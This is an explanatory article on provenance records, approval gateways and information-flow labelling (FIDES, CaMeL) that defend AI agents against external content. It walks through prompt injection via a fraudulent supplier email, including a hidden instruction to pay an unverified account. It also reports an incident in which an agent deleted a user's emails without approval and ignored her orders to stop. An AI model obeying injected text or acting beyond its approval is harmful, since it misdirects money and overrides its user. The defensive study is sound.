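# Provenance and approval checks for AI agents that act on external content

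## Why agents that act on external content need source records and approvals

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, together with the program that runs it. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent can also send a payment, change a customer record or run code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national security agencies wrote together, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and can act without a person stepping in.

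Much of what an agent reads before it acts is external content, meaning anything that someone other than its user or operator may have written, such as emails, web pages, shared files and messages from other agents. Provenance and approval checks limit what this content can cause an agent to do. The system records where an action's inputs came from and who approved the action, and a program outside the model checks those records before the action runs.

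### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents follow the same pattern. The program builds a prompt, the text the model reads, from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with stated arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

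The model never accesses the bank or the mailbox directly. It outputs a request for ordinary software to carry out, so another program can intervene before that happens.

Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt plus the latest output, so the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of every opened email end up in one long document, the model's context. Codex attaches roles to the messages in it (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority), but a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the text. When a session nears the context's maximum length (the context window), the program replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

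In a hypothetical company, an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay the invoices due this week. The agent has three tools: `read_email`, `get_supplier_record` and `send_payment`. One email, apparently from a regular supplier, contains an invoice for $48,200 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The email gives an account ending in 4417, but the company's supplier record lists one ending in 0962. To call `send_payment`, the model must fill in an account number, and by then both numbers are in its context.

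### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection is text in external content that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The supplier's email could likewise contain a line in white type telling the agent to pay the new account today without checking the supplier record.

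The weakness arises because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. A database can take a query and a user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Programmers used that separation to bring SQL injection, the database version of this attack, under control. For language models, developers mark external passages as data and train the models to favour instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder but doubts that they will ever stop them altogether. He is more wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording.

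The email doesn't need to contain an instruction. "Our bank details have changed" is a claim that honest suppliers also make. A model that treats this claim as true will pay 4417 without following a command, so a detector of hidden commands would not catch it. In both versions, someone with no right to spend the company's money has decided where it goes.

Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a program's authority gets the program to misuse it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write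 because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

No single component had malfunctioned. Hardy considered obvious patches, such as having the compiler refuse certain file names, but found that they would block legitimate uses or miss other sensitive files. He believed the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then use the user's permission to write the user's output and its own permission to write its statistics.

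The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the company's authority to pay, the email's writer supplies the account number, and the bank receives a valid request from a customer. TechInformed, a trade outlet, reports that the six-agency guidance also describes a confused deputy scenario. David C thinks the agent's case is worse than the compiler's because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He argues that designers should therefore constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

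He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from paying suppliers, because it has to read their emails to do so. A company that wants the agent to read an email without letting the email's author choose which account is paid needs to know which input each argument came from.

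### What an ordinary log leaves out

Most systems keep a log of events in order of time. For the invoice it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | User request | Pay the invoices due this week |
| 09:14:06 | `read_email` | Invoice for $48,200; "new" account ending 4417 |
| 09:14:09 | `get_supplier_record` | Account on file ending 0962 |
| 09:14:15 | `send_payment` | $48,200 to account ending 4417 |
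| 09:14:16 | Result | Payment accepted |

Anyone who reads this log the next day will match the digits and conclude that the account number came from the email. That is probably right, but it is a guess from matching text and could easily be wrong. If a colleague had copied 4417 from the same email into the supplier record on Monday, both sources would show 4417, and nobody could tell from the log which one the model had used. The order of events doesn't reliably show the source either, because the supplier lookup comes directly before the payment in the table, but the payment went to a different account from the one in the supplier record.

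*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, notes that a chronological log often doesn't state which steps influenced later ones, and that the order of steps doesn't establish that one depended on another. Software can log directly that a tool ran and what it returned. To find out whether that output shaped a later action, somebody has to replay the run, remove an input to see if the action changes, or track the data as it moves.

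Asking the agent for its reasons is not enough. The survey ranks an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. To block unsafe actions, the survey recommends keeping records for each tool call and each of its arguments, which here include the account number. A provenance record notes the source of each argument, which is missing from the log.

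### Checks on form and judgments about content

Once the account number has a source attached, a program can apply a rule such as "the account in `send_payment` must come from `get_supplier_record`". This is a structural check, which tests the form of the records (sources, links, signatures, approvals) and does not judge whether the content is true or wise. The program does not have to interpret the email, so an attacker cannot influence the check with persuasive wording.

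The check stops the payment to 4417 whether the email is fraudulent or the supplier really did change banks. It also allows a payment to a fraudster's account if somebody has already entered that account in the supplier record.

Deciding whether the email is genuine, or whether the company owes $48,200 at all, requires judging content. A clerk can do this by calling the supplier on a known number, and a second model can do it by rating emails for signs of fraud. These judgments can clear the honest supplier and may catch the tampered record. But a model that makes them has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker could steer it in the same way as the agent. It seems better to have the structural check hold the payment and a person call the supplier.

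### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the gateway

The company could instruct the agent to pay only accounts in the supplier record and to ask before doing anything else. Or it could enforce this rule in a gateway, a program outside the model that every consequential tool call must pass through. Codex uses elements of both approaches. Its prompt describes the permissions and when to ask the user, while a sandbox confines the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other servers run outside that sandbox, and Bolin notes that they must enforce their own limits.

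In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox after testing it for weeks on a small one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot in which she types "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything" while the agent continues issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

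Accounts of the damage to Yue's inbox differ. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells agent software, puts it at over 200 emails deleted or archived. Fortune (2026) puts it at her entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain because it rests on Yue's own account. She had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed something.

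Experiments make her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction*, by a different team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a test modelled on the incident. An agent reviewed an inbox under the rule "don't act until I tell you to", and after compaction it received a message such as "continue" that authorised nothing. It deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in recordings of real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

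*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on requests that would break a stated rule. The models never broke the rule when the full history was in view, but they broke it in 30% of attempts after the history was compacted. The increase was mainly in violations of company-specific rules, which a model has no reason to follow unless they are in view. Violations of one such rule, a ban on purchases above $100, rose by 43 percentage points.

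Keeping the rule somewhere that compaction leaves alone helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. When Chen put the rule in a system message that the program preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. In the inbox experiment, however, the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. That was one model in one set-up, and Chen's agents did better, but a 13% failure rate would be too high for payments.

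A gateway would have held each deletion until it found an approval in its own store, which compaction cannot affect, so the agent would not have needed to remember anything. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The screenshot shows OpenClaw running terminal commands against the mailbox, so a check on a "delete email" tool would have achieved little while the agent could still use the terminal.

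### Two questions before the action runs

A gateway holding the $48,200 payment needs answers to two questions: where did its inputs come from, and who authorised exactly this?

The clerk asked for a week's invoices to be paid but named no account, and may never have opened the email. The provenance record would show that account 4417 came from external content, and the approval record would show that nobody had agreed to send money there.

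A good answer to one question does not settle the other. A manager might approve a payment of $48,200 to the account ending 0962, but if the agent then sends the money to the account ending 4417, the approval does not cover that payment. Or the agent might take the account from the supplier record, as it should, when nobody has confirmed that the company owes the money.

The approver needs to see the source as well. A clerk who sees only "Pay invoice, $48,200?" has little basis for a decision and, after enough such prompts, may stop reading them. If the prompt also shows that the account number came from an email and differs from the one on file, the clerk knows to call the supplier.

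## What to put in a provenance record

The clerk can see that account 4417 came from an email only if the program running the agent recorded the email when the agent read it and linked that record to the payment. The record's designer must decide which events to keep, how finely to divide them and how to store the links between them. Software can log some of those links as they happen, but only an experiment or a person's judgment can establish the others.

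### Which events to record

The arguments of `send_payment` came through the model's context, so the record must include everything that entered that context. For the invoice run, this means the clerk's request, the standing instructions, the email, and every tool call with its arguments, result and any error.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions, called memory. Suppose the invoice agent read the supplier's email last month and saved the note "supplier now banks at 4417". When it reads the note today, the number appears to come from the company's own system. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory item with its source, the time, the agent that wrote it and what that agent did to the source. A reader can then tell a copied fact from a summary or an inference. Each time an agent retrieves an item, they would also record the query it used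 and the steps that later received the item.

Messages from other agents need similar treatment. The message "Account verified" from a purchasing agent is of little use unless the record also shows who sent it, the sender's task, the evidence it cited and whether anybody checked that evidence.

The record should also include the rules and settings that applied when the agent acted, since they may have changed by the time an auditor reads it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version and prompt template were in use that day and who approved them, but those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They propose logging configuration changes and approvals in the same record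 as the technical events. An approval event names the person who decided, the reason, what the approval applies to, any limits on it and the supporting documents. Their design covers building and deploying a model, not single actions by an agent, but an approval for one payment needs the same fields.

"The invoice agent did it" is also too vague to identify who acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (a model with a particular system prompt and set of tools), the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. These can vary independently. For example, a company can change the system prompt without changing the model, and can run thousands of copies of one configuration at once. Many companies could not record all four today. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations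 treat agents as identities in their own right, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key, the bank's log cannot show which of them made a payment.

### How finely to record

A rule about the account number in a payment needs a provenance record with a separate entry for each argument, because a single call can mix sources. The payee's name may come from the supplier record and the account number from an email. A record for the whole run would show that the agent had read some emails and supplier data and had then made a payment, and a record for each step would list the calls in order, but neither would show where the account number came from.

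Records can also track single claims, which suits an agent that writes reports, or single tokens, which requires the most resources. Wang and colleagues consider run-level records enough for a coarse audit and step-level records enough for debugging, but say that facts in a written answer need checking claim by claim. For the invoice agent, it seems sensible to log every step and to record arguments separately only for tools that move money, change records or run code.

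### Logs, provenance graphs and evidence graphs

In the log of the invoice run, one line holds both the `read_email` call and the text it returned. A provenance graph records the call as an event with an actor, a start and an end. It stores the text as a separate item, so that software can compare its content with other content. A typed link connects the call to the text, and more links connect the text to the steps that received it.

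The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such graphs in 2013, called W3C PROV. It has three main kinds of node:

- An entity is a piece of data, such as the email's text or the account number in the payment.
- An activity is something that happens over time, such as the `read_email` call.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. In this vocabulary, the clerk is an agent as well as the software.

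The links have fixed names. The `used` link runs from an activity to an entity it consumed, `wasGeneratedBy` from an entity to the activity that produced it, and `wasDerivedFrom` from one entity to another that it copies, summarises or otherwise transforms. An auditor can follow these links from the payment back to the email.

PROV has no terms for prompts or model calls, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents a model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a named model and generates a response. Each tool run is another activity, linked to its inputs, its outputs and any model calls that informed it. The vocabulary is meant for agent workflows in general, and the paper's example is a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses control settings for a metal 3D printer layer by layer. Each choice feeds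 into the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the part. With the provenance graph, an engineer can trace a strange decision at layer 2 back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected.

The surrounding software captures all of this. Once a developer adds a line above a tool's code, the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Souza and colleagues have so far shown only that such queries work on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They did not report how often the links are right or how much capturing this data slows the system.

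For the invoice agent, this graph would trace the payment to a model response, the response to a prompt, and the prompt to everything in it. An auditor would find equally good paths from the payment to the email and to the supplier record, so the graph, though accurate, would not show where 4417 came from.

An evidence graph links each claim to the material that supports or contradicts it. Wang and colleagues converted a full provenance graph into an evidence graph to see what would be lost. The evidence graph kept seven of the 20 links in their example and added four, which marked content that might have reached a claim without anybody judging whether it supported the claim. The 13 dropped links included the one showing that a tool call depended on a particular argument value, which a payment check needs. Software can compute the evidence graph from the full graph but cannot do the reverse,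 so a company that needs both should store the full graph.

### Nine kinds of link

Wang and colleagues define nine links for agent runs, some taken from PROV and some new. The invoice examples here are invented, and each row is a separate possibility.

| Link | Meaning | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave an item to a step | The prompt for the payment contained the email and the supplier record | Log it |
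| Generate | A step produced an item | `read_email` returned the email's text | Log it |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A colleague overwrote the account in the supplier record | Log it if the store keeps versions; otherwise infer it |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Without the email, the agent would have made no payment | Log it if the software started the step on an event; otherwise replay the run |
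| Depend-on | A step would have run differently without an item | Without the email, the money would have gone to 0962 | Replay the run or track the data |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The account number in the payment is a copy of the one in the email | Compare the contents, or rely on the agent's report |
| Support | One item's content, taken as true, justifies a claim or action | A delivery note justifies the claim that the goods arrived | Human or model judgment |
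| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | 4417 and 0962 cannot both be the supplier's only current account | Human or model judgment |
| Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, makes an item unusable | The supplier confirms by phone that it never changed banks | Human or model judgment |

The ordinary call log already contains the Use and Generate links, and logging more detail, even down to single tokens, adds no new kind of link. For a company that must reconstruct actions later, Wang and colleagues recommend logging at step level and spending money on replaying runs and on clear rules for annotators rather than on more detailed logs. They also found that published benchmarks label few of these links, so a company cannot easily measure how well its system recovers them.

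That advice suits an auditor with weeks to work, but a gateway has to approve or block a payment before it goes through. That leaves no time for replays or an annotator, so the software has to supply the source of each sensitive argument during the run.

### Testing whether an input changed the action

To replay the invoice run, an engineer loads the saved prompt into the same model version with the same settings. The tools return their saved results instead of running again, so no second payment goes out. The engineer then removes the email, or changes 4417 in it to another number, and checks whether the account in `send_payment` changes.

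A model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the engineer has to run both versions several times and compare how often each account appears. Each item in the context also needs its own test. With 15 items and 20 runs for each, testing one payment would take 300 model calls, plus 20 for the unaltered version.

Replay can also miss a real source. If the email and the supplier record both contain 4417, the payment still goes to 4417 when the engineer removes only one of them, so the tests suggest that it depended on neither. The engineer would have to remove both together to see the effect.

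A less demanding method is to compare each argument with every item in the context and record where the same value occurs. This works well for a full account number, which is unlikely to match by chance, but badly for "yes" or "$100". It fails if the agent has rewritten the value or inferred it from several sources. If two items match, the record should list both, because choosing one would be a guess.

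The software doesn't have to guess where an account number came from if the model writes a reference, such as "the account field of supplier record 311", instead of the number itself. The gateway would then copy the value from that field, so it can log the source as a fact. Rules that label data as trusted or untrusted depend on this kind of tracking. The model still chooses which reference to write, however, and text in an email could influence that choice.

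### Judging whether a source supports a claim

Whether a source supports a claim depends only on the contents of the two, so a delivery note supports the claim that the goods arrived even if the agent never opened it. In Wang and colleagues' definition, an annotator assumes the source is true and judges whether it justifies the claim strongly enough to pass a threshold set in advance. If nobody states the threshold, two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

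If we take the source as true, the email giving the supplier's account as 4417 supports the claim "the supplier's account is 4417", even if a criminal wrote it. The record therefore needs a separate field for the source's authority. The annotator must also state precisely what the payment requires. If the requirement is "the company has confirmed this account with the supplier", the email does not support it.

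### What the software logs and what the model reports

The agent might add an explanation to its payment request, such as "Account taken from the supplier record." Wang and colleagues would label this link "declared" because the agent reported it. They distinguish declared links from "instrumented" links, which the surrounding software logged, and "inferred" links, which a person or model worked out afterwards. The "declared" label also applies to a source that the model mentions in its written reasoning.

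The email's author can influence a link that the agent declares. A hidden line in the email could tell the agent to cite the supplier record as its source, and a gateway that relied on the agent's declaration would then be trusting the attacker's text. A log entry from the program that ran the tool avoids this weakness, provided the agent cannot write to the log.

Declared links are still worth keeping under their own label. If the agent cites the supplier record but the number matches only the email, the mismatch is a reason to hold the payment. Separate labels also let an auditor count how often the agent cites a source that doesn't support its claim.

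### Making changes to the record detectable

Anyone with access to an ordinary log file can alter it. After a fraud, an employee could change 4417 to 0962 in the payment entry and make it look as though the agent had used the account on file.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the chain stores a hash of its own content together with the previous entry's hash:

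`hash_4 = SHA-256(entry_4 + hash_3)`

If the employee edits entry 4, its stored hash no longer matches its content. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 5, which was built on the old value, so the employee would have to recalculate every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that works this way. Its checking function recalculates the chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

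The weakness is that SHA-256 involves no secret. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the whole chain in moments, and the result will pass the check. Several additions make this harder:

- With a digital signature, the gateway signs each entry with a private key, and an editor without that key cannot produce a valid replacement. The agent must have no access to the key.
- Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones until a set date.
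- With outside anchoring, the company regularly sends the latest hash to an independent timestamping service. Even someone who holds the signing key cannot then rewrite earlier entries without contradicting the outside copy.

Anchoring also catches deletions at the end of the chain. If somebody removes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain, so an auditor can't detect the deletion just by recalculating it, although Ojewale and colleagues list truncation among the changes this method detects. The auditor also has to know from another source where the chain should end.

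These measures show that nobody has altered the entries since the gateway wrote them, but not that the entries were true. If faulty matching software recorded the supplier record as the source of 4417, the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain also does not reveal events that nobody logged, so the company should compare its records with the bank's statement and investigate any payment that has no entry.

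Few agent systems seem to have even this protection. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of observability and provenance systems and found none that mentioned tamper evidence or signing. An unprotected log may be acceptable for debugging, where the company reads its own records, but it is a poor basis for an outside audit because the company being audited could have edited it.

### Content credentials on incoming files

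Content credentials are signed statements of how a file came about, attached before the agent reads it. The main standard is C2PA, named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that creates or edits an image, video or document can attach the statement and tie it to the file with a hash. If the supplier's invoicing program signed its PDFs, the company could check which certificate holder had signed the invoice and whether anybody had changed the account number since. The provenance record would then have stronger evidence of the invoice's origin than the sender's name on an email.

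A fraudster can put a valid signature on a false invoice using their own certificate, so the company has to check that the signer is the supplier it expects. A missing credential proves little, because programs often strip credentials when they convert or re-save a file. The credential also covers only the file's own history. It doesn't record which parts the agent used or who approved the payment, so it can be one field in a provenance record but cannot replace the record.

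### Storage, privacy and retention

Each new prompt repeats the previous one, so saving every prompt in full wastes space. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the full prompts come to about 20.1 million tokens. Saving each item once and listing which items each prompt contained takes 200,000 tokens plus the lists. Ojewale and colleagues warn that continuous use can still generate millions of entries, so the company also needs tools to search them and identify violations.

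Privacy is a harder problem. A complete record of the invoice run contains the supplier's bank details, the text of its emails and a minute-by-minute account of what the clerk did. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main record and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. They also suggest logging each export of the record and caution against using such logs to monitor staff.

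Hashing alone does not hide short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Keeping the text outside the chain also lets the company delete an email when its retention period ends. The chain will still pass the check because it contains only the email's hash. But after the deletion, nobody can replay the run or confirm that 4417 appeared in the email. Wang and colleagues note that removing private material can remove what an auditor would want to check, and they describe this conflict as unresolved. One compromise is to set a short retention period for the full text and a longer one for the few fields that the payment check used, subject to any legal minimum for keeping logs.

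### The record for the invoice payment

Suppose the agent asks to send $48,200 to the account ending 4417 and the gateway stops the request. The record could then look like this. "Matched" means software found the value by comparing texts, and "declared" means the agent reported it.

| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Record and run | `act-2291` in `run-0388` | Logged |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:14:15 UTC | Logged |
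| Requester | Accounts clerk, user `u-117` | Logged |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Logged, as the provider reports them |
| Agent configuration | Version 14, with a hash of its system prompt and tool list | Logged |
| Process | Certificate of the running instance | Logged |
| Delegated authority | Token to pay suppliers on the clerk's behalf | Logged |
| Items in the prompt | 1: system prompt; 2: clerk's request; 3: supplier's email; 4: supplier record 311 | Logged |
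| Memory items read | None | Logged |
| Messages from other agents | None | Logged |
| Tool | `send_payment` | Logged |
| Payee | Supplier's name, found in items 3 and 4 | Matched |
| Amount | $48,200, found in item 3 | Matched |
| Account | Ending 4417, found in item 3; item 4 has 0962 | Matched |
| Agent's stated source | "Supplier's current bank details" | Declared |
| Policy | Payment rules, version 7: the account must come from `get_supplier_record` | Logged |
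| Check | Failed: the account does not match item 4 | Logged |
| Approval | None | Logged |
| Decision | Hold the payment and ask the clerk | Logged |
| Tool result | None, because the payment has not run | Logged |
| Full text | Encrypted store; deletion date for each item | Logged |
| Integrity | Previous entry's hash, this entry's hash, gateway's signature | Logged |

Each item in the prompt has its own entry. The email's entry would hold the message ID, the sender's address, the arrival time, a keyed hash of the text and a label marking it as external content. The memory and message fields contain "None" rather than a blank, because a blank could also mean the recording software had failed.

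The amount also came from the email. The rule in force covers only the account number, so it would not have stopped a payment of the wrong amount to 0962. The company may accept that risk for small invoices and require a matching purchase order for large ones. The purchase order would add another item and link to the record.

When the clerk calls the supplier, the answer goes into a new entry that points back to `act-2291`. If the supplier never changed banks, the new entry invalidates the email's claim about 4417 and leaves the original entry in place. An auditor can then see what information the gateway had at 09:14 and what the company learned afterwards.

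## Blocking actions by labelling data as trusted or untrusted

The gateway held payment `act-2291` because of a rule about one argument of one tool. A company whose agent has 50 tools and reads from 20 sources would need many such rules and would probably miss some. Information-flow control needs fewer rules. It gives every piece of data one label for how far the company trusts its source and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, software combines the labels, and the gateway checks the combined labels against a policy before each tool call.

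*SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, traces the two labels to computer security models from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's model stops secret data from reaching anyone without clearance. Biba's model, which matters more for a payment, stops untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

### How labels combine

In its simplest form, the integrity label has two values: T for trusted and U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the item. When the agent derives a new item from several others, the new item takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. The symbol ⊔, called the join, stands for this combination:

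```
T ⊔ T = T      T ⊔ U = U      U ⊔ U = U
readers(x) ⊔ readers(y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)     if z derives from x and y
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an office assistant that answers Alex's emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply that draws on both. Since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, the agent cannot send that reply to Marco without asking.

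The symbol `⊑` orders labels, and `x ⊑ y` means that label y is at least as restrictive as label x. So T ⊑ U, and removing readers from a list makes it more restrictive. A set of labels ordered this way, in which every pair has a join, is called a lattice. If the confidentiality label is just "public" or "secret", the lattice has four points. (T, public) is at the bottom and (U, secret) is at the top. Between them are (U, public) and (T, secret), neither of which is more restrictive than the other. Data can move up the lattice freely but can move down only if somebody makes an exception.

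The policy sets the most restrictive label that each tool call and each argument may carry. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the check in this way:

```
allow f(a1, ..., an)  only if
    label(call) ⊑ policy(f)   and   label(ai) ⊑ policy(ai) for every i
```

Here `label(call)` is the combined label of everything the model had read when it decided to make the call.

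### The check applied to the invoice

Suppose the company gives the supplier's email the label (U, {clerk, supplier, bank}) and the supplier record the label (T, {clerk, manager, bank}). The company's policy for `send_payment` requires the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted. The amount may be untrusted, because it always comes from an invoice. The bank must be a permitted reader of everything the agent sends it.

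| Where the account number came from | Its label | Integrity check | Bank may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email (4417) | (U, {clerk, supplier, bank}) | U ⊑ T is false | Yes | Hold |
| The supplier record (0962) | (T, {clerk, manager, bank}) | T ⊑ T is true | Yes | Pay |
| A model that had read both (0962) | (U, {clerk, bank}) | U ⊑ T is false | Yes | Hold |

In the top two rows, the software copied the number directly from a field, and the model that decided to pay had not read the email. In the bottom row, an ordinary agent read everything and wrote the right number itself. The gateway still holds the payment because it cannot determine whether the email influenced what the model wrote.

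The main objection to using labels with language models is that the untrusted label spreads, which researchers call label creep or taint explosion. Any word in the context may affect any later word, so the cautious rule is to give everything a model writes the combined label of everything it has read. After the agent reads one email, its context has the label T ⊔ U = U, and stays U for the rest of the run. The agent then can't pay anyone without help, including suppliers whose emails it has not opened yet.

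### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planning model

One answer is to keep the email out of the context of the model that decides what to do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent at Microsoft called FIDES that works like this. On the invoice, a run would go as follows:

1. The clerk's request enters the context with the label T.
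2. `read_email` returns the email with a label on each field. The sender's address can be T if the company's mail server has authenticated it. The body is U, which is more restrictive than the context, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model calls `get_supplier_record` with the sender's address. The record comes back as T, and the model can read it.
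4. To get the amount, the planning model sends a question and the name of the hidden variable to a second model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the label U.
5. The planning model calls `send_payment` with the account from the record and the name of the variable that holds the amount. FIDES substitutes the real values, with their labels, and runs the check.

The context is still labelled T at the end, so the agent can go on to the next invoice. Simon Willison proposed this split between a model with tools and a quarantined model without them in 2023 and called it Dual LLM. Unlike Dual LLM, FIDES hides only the data that would change the context's label, so the planning model can still read trusted results directly.

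For the lookup in step 3, as for any tool call, FIDES labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If the agent had looked up the supplier by a company name in the body of the email, the record would have been labelled U and the payment to 0962 would have failed the check. It should fail in that case, because whoever chose the name also chose which supplier would be paid.

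Some tasks require the planning model to have information about the hidden text. For example, if the task is to pay only the invoices due this week, the model's next step depends on whether this invoice is due. The model could open the variable, but then its context would become U. FIDES therefore also lets it query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The software that generates the answer can enforce this restriction, so the email's author cannot pass a sentence to the planning model.

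FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, in order of how much information it can carry:

```
yes/no  ⊑  choice from a fixed list  ⊑  free text
```

A policy can then accept (U, yes/no) for a payment and refuse (U, free text). A hostile email could still make an invoice look due when it isn't. If the quarantined model had to pick a supplier from an approved list of 200, the email could influence fewer than eight bits, and at worst that answer would send the money to another approved supplier. The amount in step 4 has no such limit. A hidden instruction in the email could lead the quarantined model to return $84,200 instead of $48,200, and the policy above would allow the payment.

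### CaMeL: writing the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter about when the plan is made. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program from it. Ordinary software then runs the program. For one invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email  = read_email(from="supplier")
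amount = ask_quarantined_model("What is the amount due?", email)
record = get_supplier_record(email.sender)
send_payment(record.name, amount, record.account)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and has no tools. Each value has a label recording where it came from and who may read it, and the software checks these labels before each tool runs. Nothing in the email can add a line to the program, because the program is written before the model reads the email.

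That also limits what CaMeL can do. Kolluri and colleagues point out that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can choose to open a variable and accept the consequences. CaMeL could not carry out a clerk's request to "do whatever the auditor's email asks". This hardly matters for paying invoices, since the steps are the same every time.

### What the designs achieved on AgentDojo

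Most of this research uses the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and a set of attack tasks, such as sending money to a criminal. Each test pairs a user task with an attack from the same setting and plants the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. Software then checks the final state of the simulation to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

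Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything, each with the label checks on and off. Their attack names the tools available to the agent. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test with GPT-4o.

| Agent and model | Checks | Workspace | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
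|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, GPT-4o | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |
| Basic, o1 | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | – |
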